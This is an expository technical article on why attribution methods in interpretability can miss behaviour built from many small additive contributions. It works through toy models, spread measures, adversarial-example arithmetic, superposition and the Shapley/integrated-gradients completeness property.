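# Why attribution methods miss behavior produced by many small contributions

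## What attribution methods measure

An attribution method explains a machine-learning model's output by giving each of many parts a numerical score for how much it contributed. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) groups these methods by what they score: features of the input (pixels in an image, words in a text), examples in the training data, or components inside the model. Input scores and component scores both describe a single run of a trained model, and much the same techniques produce both.

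Engineers use these scores to trace mistaken predictions, look for bias, and find the parts of a model that produce a behavior. Readers usually see the scores as a ranking or a heat map in which a few large values stand out. This works well when a few parts produce most of the behavior, but less well when it comes from hundreds or thousands of small contributions that add up, because no single value stands out.

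### From an input to a choice

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If an answer has probability p, its log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which is zero when p is 1/2 and positive when p is higher. When a question has only two possible answers and the model picks the more likely one, it picks a given answer exactly when that answer's log-odds are positive. Over a whole vocabulary, the most likely token can have a probability below 1/2, so researchers often compare two candidate tokens instead. Subtracting one token's logit from the other's gives the log-odds between them.

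Attribution needs a scale on which contributions add, and log-odds provide one. *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves that raising an answer's logit by c, with the other logits fixed, raises its log-odds by exactly c. Independent pieces of evidence also add on this scale. Equal changes in logit can, however, produce very different changes in probability. Moving an answer from 99% to 99.9999% takes a rise of 9.22 in its logit but changes its probability by less than one percentage point. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components contribute.

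### The residual stream as a sum

Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, suit attribution because their parts combine by addition. For each token, the model keeps one vector of numbers, which starts as a representation of the token itself (its embedding). Each layer adds to that vector. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens, and neurons in feed-forward blocks (MLPs) each add a fixed vector multiplied by how strongly the neuron is active. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

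At the end, a matrix converts the final total into logits. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so the logit of a token splits into one term per part. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the split out in full. In simplified form it is:

logit = contribution of the embedding + sum of the heads' contributions + sum of the neurons' contributions

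Reading one term off this sum is called direct logit attribution. When *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) applied the decomposition, the terms added up to the model's actual logits to within 0.0001. For Meta's 2023 model Llama-2-7b-chat, Wang and colleagues counted 1,057 terms: 1 embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 feed-forward blocks. Splitting the feed-forward blocks into neurons would give far more terms.

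In factual recall, a model can reach the right answer by adding up several contributions. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studies how the model Pythia-2.8b completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads respond to the subject and raise the scores of words connected with the Colosseum, including Italy and Rome. Other heads respond to the word "country" and raise the scores of many country names. Most of the mechanisms cannot produce the answer alone, but Italy gets the highest score because their contributions to it add up. Only a modest number of heads matter in this case, but contributions can add up in the same way across any number of heads.

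Layer normalization limits what an analyst can learn from the sum. Before the last matrix, the model divides the final vector by a measure of its spread. The terms add up if the analyst keeps the divisor from the original run, but removing a term would also change the divisor. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the resulting discrepancy for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. Direct logit attribution differed from the effect of subtracting a head's output at the end by 49% of the average effect. In a version of the model that they had retrained to work without normalization, the difference was zero.

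The other, more fundamental limit is that later heads and neurons compute their outputs nonlinearly from what earlier ones have added. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* stresses that a change to an early term alters every later term in ways that the sum does not predict. The split therefore records exactly what each part added in one run, but does not predict what the model would have done without that part.

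### Units, baselines and scores

A unit is any part of a model or its input that receives a score, such as a token, pixel, attention head, neuron or learned feature. The analyst chooses the units, and the same behavior can look different when they are larger or smaller. For example, a feed-forward block may have a large score while a thousand neurons inside it each have a small score.

Every score also depends on a baseline, the reference input or activation that stands for the unit being absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common choices, including a vector of zeros, the average over a population, a draw from the training data and a blurred copy of the image. For text, which has no natural blank, Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of university course notes on attribution, suggests padding tokens, average embeddings or random text, and warns that the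 choice can change the scores dramatically. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a ranking means little until its author states them.

Five kinds of attribution come up repeatedly in this field:

- Gradients measure how fast the output changes when a unit changes very slightly. A saliency map displays the sizes of these gradients across the input, for example as brighter pixels or darker words.
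- Attention weights are the proportions in which an attention head draws on the tokens available to it. They come free with every run and are easy to take for importance scores, though Ferrando and colleagues note that researchers generally regard the raw weights as unfaithful explanations.
- Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's payoff among its players. A unit's value is the change it makes when it joins, averaged over all the orders in which the units could join.
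- Ablation replaces a unit's value with zero, with an average or with the value from another input, and records what happens to the output. Researchers call the last variant activation patching, and they choose the other input to differ only in the respect they want to study.
- Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are units that a second, separately trained network supplies by rewriting an activation vector as a sum of a few learned features plus an error term. The analyst still has to score them, usually with gradients or ablation.

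*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes attribution to a language model's internal computations as an open problem. Replacing activations one unit at a time measures causal effects directly but requires a separate run of the model for each unit, and a complete account would need a run for every combination of units. For 1,000 units, that is 2 to the power of 1,000 runs, a number with 302 digits. Gradients cover all the units in a single backward pass, but they can miss the computations that matter causally. Other methods train a mask to learn which units to switch off. They avoid both problems, but they need careful tuning and their training is sometimes unstable.

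### A model with 1,000 equal units

An invented model with 1,000 units, each either present or absent, illustrates the difficulty with many weak contributions. The log-odds of a particular answer are −15 plus 0.02 for each unit present, and the model chooses that answer when they are positive. In the baseline, every unit is absent.

| Units present | Log-odds | Probability of the answer | Does the model choose it? |
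|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.00 | 0.9933 | Yes |
| 999 | 4.98 | 0.9932 | Yes |
| 990 | 4.80 | 0.9918 | Yes |
| 751 | 0.02 | 0.5050 | Yes |
| 750 | 0.00 | 0.5000 | No |
| 500 | −5.00 | 0.0067 | No |
| 10 | −14.80 | 0.0000004 | No |
| 0 | −15.00 | 0.0000003 | No |

When all the units are present, the model gives the answer a probability of more than 99%. Removing any one of them lowers that probability by about 0.00013, which few analysts would notice or report. The ten largest contributions (any ten, since all are equal) add up to 0.2 out of a total of 20, or 1%. Yet without the units the probability would be about three in ten million, and the model needs at least 751 of them to choose the answer.

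On the log-odds scale, a gradient, an ablation and a Shapley value all give each unit in this model a score of 0.02, which is exactly what it contributes, and the 1,000 scores add up to the full 20. Attribution failures are usually blamed on interactions, meaning joint effects that differ from the sum of the separate ones. *Week 7* lists "highly distributed concepts" among the cases where attribution fails, and the reason it gives is that such concepts depend on complex interactions among many tokens. This model has no interactions, even though its concept is as distributed as it could be.

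Real models are less tidy than the invented one. Wang and colleagues told Llama-2-7b-chat to answer factual questions truthfully without using the correct word. For example, it had to say where the Golden Gate Bridge is without saying "California". They then ranked the model's 1,057 components by how much each one helped to suppress the forbidden answer. The top 35 were enough to reproduce the full suppression, so this behavior is much more concentrated than the one in the invented model. The components' individual effects also added up to less than their joint effect, so the components interacted to some extent. The invented model is an extreme case, useful for ruling out explanations that do not apply.

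### Four places where the failure could lie

Even when the scores are right, the way an analyst summarizes them may be misleading. An analyst with 1,000 scores has to condense them, and the usual summaries (a top-ten list, a histogram, a statement that most values are near zero) leave out the total. In the invented model, every score is small, so the small scores make up the entire total. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that in one of its experiments the middle half of the components' scores lay within 0.0003 of zero, while a few scores ran up to about 1.2. The paper concludes that only a small fraction of the components carry meaningful attribution. Given how large the top scores are, that may well be correct, but the narrow band around zero does not establish it, because the conclusion also depends on how many small scores there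 are and whether they add up or cancel.

Noise may also explain why attribution methods miss small contributions. Exact Shapley values take too much computation for large numbers of units, so researchers estimate them from samples, and gradients only approximate the effect of removing a unit. An error of 0.05 in a score hardly matters for a unit that contributes 3, but it is more than twice the contribution of a unit that contributes 0.02. A ranking of units that small would mostly reflect the errors in their scores.

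The problem may instead arise when the score is converted into a choice. Contributions add up on the log-odds scale, but the choice changes abruptly when the total crosses zero. Starting from the full model, an analyst can remove any 249 units without changing the answer. Removing one more changes it, although that unit contributed the same 0.02 as the others. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that pass-or-fail measures such as accuracy can make real contributors look unimportant because none of them moves the total across the threshold alone, or can give all the credit to whichever one does.

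The last candidate is the selection of units. Many studies use scores to decide which parts of a model to keep and study, and set the rest aside. Arora and colleagues, for instance, learn a ranking of the units and then measure how much of the behavior remains when only the top-ranked units stay active, from 0.1% of the units up to all of them. If the behavior is concentrated, a small set is enough to preserve it. In the invented model, keeping 1% of the units recovers only 1% of the total contribution. Even with half of the units kept, the model still gives the other answer more than 99 times in 100.

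## Additive, redundant and interacting effects, and how to measure their spread

Units that produce an effect together can combine in different ways, and researchers often call all of them "distributed". In an additive effect, each unit contributes its own share regardless of the others. In a redundant effect, any one unit is enough to produce the effect. In an interacting effect, the units have no effect until all of them are present. The table shows four units that together raise an answer's log-odds by 4 in each case.

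| Units present | Additive | Redundant | Interacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Removing one unit from the full set lowers the log-odds by 1 in the additive case and by 4 in the interacting case, but does not change them in the redundant case. Adding one unit to an empty set raises the log-odds by 4 if the unit is redundant and does not change them if it is interacting. The two tests agree only when the effect is additive. An analyst who relied on removal alone would conclude that redundant units do nothing and would credit interacting units with 4 each, or 16 in total, which is four times the real effect.

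Strictly speaking, redundancy is also a departure from additivity, because four separate effects of 4 produce a joint effect of 4. It needs its own name because a removal test misses redundant units but exaggerates the effects of interacting ones. In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) built redundant cases by optimizing two patches on an image of random noise so that an image classifier gave the same output with either patch as with both. Removal gives each patch a score of zero, although the output depends on having at least one of them. They argue that a good method should credit the two patches equally.

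### Thresholds make additive effects look redundant

Suppose a model adds up the four additive units and chooses an answer when the total exceeds a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, any one unit is enough, so the choice follows the redundant pattern. With a cutoff of 3.5, the model needs all four units, so the choice follows the interacting pattern. The underlying score is additive in both cases. Because the pattern of choices depends on the cutoff, it cannot show on its own how the units combine.

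The model with 1,000 equal units behaves in the same way. Removing any 249 units leaves its answer unchanged, so the units look redundant, but each removal reduces the log-odds margin, which starts at 5. If the units were redundant, the log-odds would stay at 5 until the last one was removed. When exactly 751 units are present, they appear to interact, because removing any one of them changes the answer.

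Measuring log-odds instead of choices removes this ambiguity in the invented model. In a real network, a flat result can also come from self-repair, in which later parts of the network offset the loss of an earlier one.

### Measures of spread

An effect is diffuse when many units each hold a small share of it, and concentrated when a few units hold most of it. Several measures put a number on the difference:

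- The top-k share is the sum of the k largest absolute attributions, divided by the sum of all the absolute attributions. In the 1,000-unit model, the top 100 units hold 10%.
- The effective number of contributors is the sum of the absolute attributions, squared, divided by the sum of the squared attributions. For the 1,000-unit model this is 20² / (1,000 × 0.02²), or 400 / 0.4, which equals 1,000.
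- The smallest flipping set is the smallest group of units whose removal changes the model's choice. In the 1,000-unit model it contains 250 units, because 250 × 0.02 equals the margin of 5.

The effective number equals 1 when a single unit has all the attribution and n when n units share it equally. The same formula is known elsewhere as the "participation ratio". Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) apply it to variances instead of attributions in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* to estimate how many dimensions a set of images fills.

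Two variations on the model show that no single measure is enough. Like the original, both start from log-odds of −15 and reach 5 with every unit present. In the lopsided model, one unit contributes 10 and 1,000 others contribute 0.01 each. In the cancelling model, 600 units contribute 0.1 each and 400 contribute −0.1 each.

| Model | Top-10 share | Effective number | Smallest flipping set |
|---|---|---|---|
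| Equal | 1% | 1,000 | 250 |
| Lopsided | 50% | 4 | 1 |
| Cancelling | 1% | 1,000 | 50 |

The lopsided model has an effective number of only 4, because squaring gives large scores much more weight than small ones. Yet removing the 1,000 small units together lowers the log-odds from 5 to −5, the same drop as removing the large unit. Keeping only the top four units, as the effective number might suggest, would therefore change the model's answer. The top-10 share is more informative here because it shows that half of the total comes from units outside the top 10.

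The cancelling model has the same effective number as the equal one but needs only a fifth as many removals, because an analyst can remove supporting units and leave the opposing ones. The flipping set also depends on the margin. If the equal model started from −19.99 instead of −15, removing any one unit would change its answer, even though the contributions would be equally spread. For an additive model, an analyst can find the smallest flipping set by removing the largest positive contributions first. When units interact, this method may fail, and finding the smallest set can require searching through combinations.

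### The same effect in a different basis

All of these numbers depend on the coordinates the analyst uses to describe the model. Suppose a network holds a vector of 1,000 activations, each equal to 1, and computes a contribution to the log-odds by multiplying each activation by 0.02 and adding the results. Each coordinate contributes 0.02, so the effective number is 1,000.

An analyst could describe the same vector using rotated axes, the first of which points equally along all 1,000 original coordinates. The vector's value on this axis is the square root of 1,000, about 31.6, and the weight is 0.02 times the same square root, about 0.632. Their product is 20, the entire effect, and the other 999 axes contribute nothing. The rotation reduces the effective number from 1,000 to 1 without changing what the network computes.

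A direction is a weighted sum over all the coordinates, treated as one quantity. Many interpretability researchers assume that networks represent concepts as directions, so that an activation vector is roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) formalize this assumption in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. If it holds, one concept can involve every neuron in a layer, and a diffuse result across neurons may only mean that neurons were the wrong units to score.

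However, finding a direction does not prove that an effect has a single cause, because any linear score depends on just one direction in a suitable basis. The number of causes depends on how the coordinates got their values. If one earlier component sets all 1,000 coordinates together, the direction reflects that shared cause, and the analyst can remove the effect in one step. If 1,000 separate inputs each set one coordinate, the direction only adds up their contributions, and the analyst still has 1,000 causes to find.

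### Adversarial images and the linear explanation

The best-known case of many tiny contributions adding up is the adversarial example in image recognition, an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable to such inputs because they behave too much like linear models. Researchers had first suspected that extreme nonlinearity was the cause.

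Their argument begins with a linear score, w·x, which multiplies each pixel value in the image x by a weight in w and adds the results. An attacker may change each pixel value by up to a small amount, ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Each change then raises the score by ε times the pixel's absolute weight. If there are n pixel values and the average absolute weight is m, the total rise is εmn. The limit on each change stays the same as the image gets larger, but the total rise grows in proportion to n.

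A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values. Suppose the average absolute weight is 0.01 and ε is 0.007, the size Goodfellow and colleagues used in their main illustration, where it matches the smallest step in an 8-bit image. The score then rises by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If the score is the log-odds of a class and starts at −5, it ends at about 5.5, and the probability of that class rises from 0.7% to 99.6%. A pixel value of average weight adds only 0.00007 to the score. If all the weights were the same size, the attacker would have to change at least 71,429 pixel values to bring the log-odds above zero.

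The result depends on coordinating the changes. If the attacker changed each pixel value by the same amount but chose the signs at random, the positive and negative effects would mostly cancel. With equal-sized weights, the typical shift in the score would be about 0.027, nearly 400 times smaller than the coordinated shift. This is why Goodfellow and colleagues consider training on random noise an inefficient defense.

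They tested the idea with the fast gradient sign method, which treats a network as linear around one image and changes every pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the network's error. For a linear classifier, this is the most damaging change possible when no pixel can change by more than ε. The attack raised the error rate of a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A nonlinear network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. These attacks used an ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the changes were easy to see. On a photograph, an imperceptible change of 0.007 was enough to alter the answer of GoogLeNet, a much larger network.

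### How the linear explanation has fared

The arithmetic is correct, but researchers have disputed whether it explains why real networks are vulnerable. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the original score w·x also grows with the number of pixels, so the attack's effect may not grow relative to that score. They enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of pixels by 51, and trained a linear classifier at each size. To make the classifier get 99% of the digits wrong, they had to alter the typical pixel by almost the same amount at both sizes, about 0.16 in the small images and 0.155 in the large ones.

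They also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image was 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise on the left half and a right half that was entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. The classifier learned similar weights for all 5,000 pixels on the right. To reach the class boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half gray, which anyone can see. The evidence is spread across thousands of pixels, but small changes cannot overturn it because the original evidence adds up across pixels just as the attacker's changes do.

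The objection is strongest when the contributions in ordinary images have the same sign. If they are independent and mostly cancel, the ordinary score typically grows only with the square root of n, while the effect of a coordinated attack still grows with n, so high dimension helps the attacker. The number of small contributions therefore matters less than how much their signs agree in normal use compared with under attack.

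Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption that networks are close to linear near an image. They developed a way to find every point at which certain networks change slope along a line between two inputs. In small image classifiers, the line from an image to its adversarial version crossed many linear pieces, and the slopes along it differed from the slope at the original image by more than 250% on average. The assumption was therefore false for the networks they tested, although attacks that rely on it still succeeded. They also found that networks trained to resist attacks were more linear than ordinary ones, which fits poorly with the view that excess linearity makes networks vulnerable.

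More recent evidence suggests that image size does matter for deep networks. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained 192 classifiers on three sets of images, each at four sizes from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. They measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed for 90% of attacks to succeed. As the number of pixels rose 39-fold, this measure fell for the most robust classifiers by a factor of about 6 on photographs of food and more than 20 on AI-generated images. These falls lie between the roughly 1,500-fold fall that a linear model would predict if the weights and the score to overcome stayed the same, and the lack of any fall that Tanay and Griffin's argument would predict. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is the cause.

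Salvatore and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that researchers still disagreed about why adversarial examples exist. They note that the linear explanation does not easily explain why attacks that take many small steps beat those that take a single large one. They propose that a network accepts far too many images as members of each class. For one standard network trained on small images with 3,072 pixel values, the images it confidently placed in a class occupied about 3,060 dimensions, as measured by the participation ratio, compared with about 10 for natural images of that class. Almost any image would then be close to one that the network confidently places in the wrong class.

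### Interference between features

Work since 2025 has revived the idea of many small effects adding up, with learned features in place of pixels. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if it gives them directions that are not quite at right angles, an arrangement called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others that overlap with it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe how an attacker could exploit this by slightly activating many features that overlap with a target feature. Each overlap adds a negligible amount to the target, but the sum can be large. The arithmetic is the same as in εmn, with overlaps between features replacing the weights.

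Gorton and Lewis used small models that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions to test whether superposition makes models vulnerable to attacks. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and training against attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they could measure superposition only indirectly and could not change it to see whether robustness changed. Their evidence that superposition causes vulnerability is therefore much stronger for the small models than for ResNet18.

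Stevinson and colleagues derived the best possible attack on a simple linear network from the overlaps between its features. An optimization algorithm found very similar attacks, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction. When the network had enough dimensions to keep its features at right angles, all 1,000 attack attempts failed. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. They present this as a refinement of the linear explanation. Linearity lets small changes add up, and the overlaps determine which changes work.

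Superposition affects the connections between features as well as the features themselves. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, use the term "interference weights" for connections that exist only because features share dimensions. They ask readers to treat the claims in this informal note with low confidence. They mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples. They also found that useful weights and interference weights can overlap in size, so discarding every small weight would remove some useful ones.

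### How thin control can get

Mathematicians have studied a simpler version of the question, in which a function maps n variables, each 0 or 1, to yes or no. The influence of a variable is the probability that flipping it changes the answer when all the variables are independent coin tosses. If one variable alone determines the answer, its influence is 1 and all the others have influence 0.

Under majority rule with 1,000 voters, a voter's influence is the probability that the other 999 split evenly enough for one vote to decide the result, which is about 0.025. A group can have much more influence than this figure suggests. If 50 of the voters agree to vote yes and the other 950 vote at random, yes wins about 94% of the time. The coordinated votes add up, as the pixel changes do, while the random votes largely cancel.

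Influence can be spread more thinly than under majority rule. Suppose 1,416 voters form 177 committees of eight, and a proposal passes if at least one committee is unanimously in favor. The proposal passes almost exactly half the time, yet each voter's influence is only about 0.004, compared with 0.021 under majority rule with as many voters. This rule combines two of the patterns from the four-unit example, since the members of a committee interact and the committees are redundant.

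Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Nathan Linial proved in 1988 that every balanced function of n variables, meaning one that outputs yes half the time, has a variable with an influence of at least c(log n)/n, where the constant c is the same for all balanced functions and all n. A simpler argument shows that the influences in a balanced function add up to at least 1, so some variable must have an influence of at least 1/n. The theorem improves this bound by a factor of log n. Functions of the committee type show that the theorem's general bound can't be improved, except for the constant.

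The theorem has little bearing on trained networks because it assumes independent coin tosses, whereas the units in a network depend on one another and on the network's inputs. It also requires balance, and a behavior that appears only in rare circumstances is far from balanced. The model with 1,000 equal units is an extreme case. It needs at least 751 of them to produce its answer, which would almost never happen if each were present or absent at random. Each unit's influence would then be less than 1 in 10^57, although together the units completely determine the answer.

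Even where the assumptions hold, the guarantee is weak. For 1,000 variables, (log n)/n is about 0.007, and for a million it is about 0.000014, before multiplying by the constant. An analyst would have to flip a variable with an influence of 0.007 in about 145 random settings, on average, to see the answer change once. The theorem also gives no method for finding which of the 1,000 variables is the influential one.

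## Completeness: scores that add up and still say little

Many attribution methods guarantee that their scores add up to the effect they explain, however many units share it. Researchers call this property completeness. If F(x) is the model's output for the input x, and F(x′) is its output at the baseline x′, a complete method satisfies:

sum of all the scores = F(x) − F(x′)

In the model with 1,000 equal units, the log-odds are 5 when every unit is present and −15 at the baseline, so a complete method has to divide the difference of 20 among the units.

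When completeness holds, the size of a score is the amount that the unit contributed to the change in output, and its sign shows whether the unit raised or lowered the output (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*). Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call completeness a sanity check on a method's accounting. They consider it clearly desirable when people use the output as a number, such as an insurance premium, and not only to pick the top label. A diffuse effect can look very different in those two uses.

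### The Shapley value and integrated gradients

When Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953, he started from axioms, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Shapley value*, lists as efficiency, symmetry and linearity. Efficiency is the game-theoretic name for completeness. Symmetry means that relabeling the players only relabels their payoffs, and linearity means that a player's payoff from two games added together is the sum of the payoffs from each. Only one rule satisfies all three, and Neyman (2001), in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, gives its formula:

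score of unit i = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Here v(S) is the output when only the units in the set S are present. The sum runs over all n! orders in which the n units could join, and P is the set of units that join before i. In any one order, adding the units one at a time moves the output from its baseline value to its full value, so their contributions add up to the whole change. Averaging over orders keeps that total.

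Shapley and Robert Aumann later studied games in which the players are so numerous that none of them matters alone. Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, describe these games as models of mass phenomena in economics, and they developed the theory in their 1974 book, *Values of Non-Atomic Games*. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan applied the resulting formula to neural networks under the name integrated gradients:

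score of unit i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The method moves all the units together in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values. It averages the gradient for unit i along the way and multiplies that average by how far the unit moved. These scores add up to the total change in the output, so the method is complete, if the gradients exist along almost all of the path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give an exception, a function that returns the larger of two inputs. When both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, they are equal at every point on the path, so the gradients don't exist.

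The two formulas nearly agree when there are many small units. Neyman states the result for outputs that depend smoothly on a few weighted sums of the units. As the largest weight shrinks toward zero, each unit's Shapley value approaches the integral along the straight path, and the error becomes small even relative to the unit's own weight. This happens because the units that precede any given one in a random order are a nearly representative sample of all the units. For example, including a random 30% of 1,000 small units at full strength gives almost the same weighted sums as including every unit at 30% strength.

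With few units, the methods can give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs. The baseline is 0 for both inputs and their actual values are 1 and 3, so the output is 1. Integrated gradients gives the first input all the credit because it is the smaller one along the entire path, while the Shapley value gives each input 1/2. Both attributions are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between them somewhat subjective.

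### Why the scores are right for additive functions

Suppose a function is additive, so that F(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ), where each term depends on one unit. Three methods then give the same scores:

- Ablating unit i changes only its own term, so the output falls by gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ).
- Adding unit i raises the output by that same difference whichever units are already present. The Shapley value is an average of identical numbers.
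- The slope of F with respect to xᵢ is the slope of gᵢ alone. Integrating it from x′ᵢ to xᵢ gives the same difference again.

Each method therefore returns exactly the unit's own term, measured from the baseline. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this for Shapley values and integrated gradients in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which otherwise criticizes both methods.

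The proof works for any number of units, so the scores for an additive effect are correct even when it has 1,000 small parts. An analyst can still overlook the effect when reading the scores. For example, if each part scores 0.02 and the table rounds to one decimal place, every score appears as 0.0 and the total of 20 is lost.

When a function is not additive, a complete set of scores can fail to show how the units combine. In the earlier example of four units that together raise the log-odds by 4, the Shapley value gives each unit 1 whether the units are additive, redundant or interacting, because in each case they are interchangeable and share a total of 4. Ablation scores differ across the three cases, with totals of 4, 0 and 16, but only because ablation is not complete. Interaction indices extend the Shapley value to show how the units combine.

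### One model, three targets

An analyst can apply these methods to the log-odds, to the probability, or to the choice itself, coded as 1 if the model picks the answer and 0 otherwise. The table gives each unit's score in the model with 1,000 equal units, and the total for all units in brackets. Gradient times input, a common shortcut, multiplies the gradient at the actual input by the unit's distance from the baseline.

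| Method | Log-odds | Probability | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.02 (20) | 0.00099 (0.993) | 0.001 (1) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.02 (20) | 0.00099 (0.993) | 0 (0) |
| Gradient times input | 0.02 (20) | 0.00013 (0.133) | 0 (0) |
| Ablation of one unit | 0.02 (20) | 0.00013 (0.134) | 0 (0) |
| Change to explain | 20 | 0.993 | 1 |

All four methods are exact on log-odds. On probability, gradient times input accounts for only 0.13 of the 0.99 because the output is saturated. At log-odds of 5, the probability is already close to 1 and hardly rises. Ablation falls short for the same reason. Integrated gradients avoids the problem by also measuring slopes where the probability is still changing. About 91% of each unit's score comes from the stretch between 60% and 90% of the way to the actual input, where the log-odds rise from −3 to 3.

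Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is responsible for the entire change from the baseline. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the path, which is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, and multiplies that average, 0.5, by the distance of 2 to get the correct score of 1. Saturation can thus hide a single dominant cause as well as a diffuse one. The diffuse case differs in that every score remains below 0.001 even after correcting for saturation.

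When the output is the model's choice, any gradient-based method fails because the output jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else. The Shapley value still works. In every order, the 751st unit to join changes the model's choice. Each unit is in that position in one of every 1,000 possible orders, so its score is 0.001.

These scores add up to 1, but they don't depend on the threshold and would be the same whether the model needed 501 units or 900. Neyman reports a more general result for weighted votes: when every voter's weight is small enough, the combined Shapley value of any group is close to its share of the total weight, as long as the quota is not too near zero or the total. In the equal model, groups of 249 and 250 units have combined scores of 0.249 and 0.25, but removing the larger group changes the answer and removing the smaller one does not.

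### How sampling noise creates a ranking

The number of possible orders of 1,000 units has 2,568 digits, so analysts estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders. The sampling error depends heavily on whether the target is log-odds or probability. For log-odds, each unit of the equal model adds 0.02 wherever it joins, so a single order gives the exact score. For probability, a unit adds more if it joins near the threshold. After 1,000 sampled orders, the standard error is about 5% of the true score, and the highest-scoring of the 1,000 equal units would typically appear to contribute roughly 16% more than average.

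Noise is worst on the choice. Each sampled order has one pivotal unit and gives every other unit zero, so a unit is pivotal once on average in 1,000 orders. The actual counts vary widely:

| Times pivotal in 1,000 orders | Expected number of units |
|---|---|
| 0 | 368 |
| 1 | 368 |
| 2 | 184 |
| 3 | 61 |
| 4 | 15 |
| 5 or more | 4 |

About 37% of the units would score zero, and a few would score at least five times the true value. The effect would look moderately concentrated. The top ten units would appear to hold about 4.4% of the total instead of 1%, and the effective number of contributors would come out near 500 instead of 1,000. The top ten from a second sample would share a unit with the first top ten only about one time in ten.

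The estimated scores still add up to exactly 1, so checking completeness doesn't reveal the error in them. Error bars would, because the standard error of each score is 0.001, as large as the score itself. Reducing the standard error to 0.0001 takes about 100,000 orders. Evaluating one order takes as many runs of the model as there are units, as Sundararajan and colleagues note, so the total here is about 100 million runs.

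Integrated gradients needs no random orderings of the units. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations were usually enough to bring the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation model needed up to 1,000. In the equal model, 5% of the total is 50 times one unit's score, but symmetry divides the error evenly, so it creates no false ranking. Units that respond differently along the path could receive different errors, and checking the total would not reveal this. Still, for a smooth output that depends on many small units, Neyman's result makes integrated gradients a substitute for the Shapley value that takes little computation and has no sampling noise.

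### What a score implies about changing a unit

Bilodeau and colleagues examine a different way to misread correct scores. They consider a user who sees a feature's attribution score and wants to know how the model would respond if that feature changed slightly. For example, a rejected loan applicant may ask whether a higher credit score would help. The user has to decide which of two behaviors the model has, such as an output that rises with the feature or one that falls. Bilodeau and colleagues judge any rule for deciding by its worst performance over all models with either behavior.

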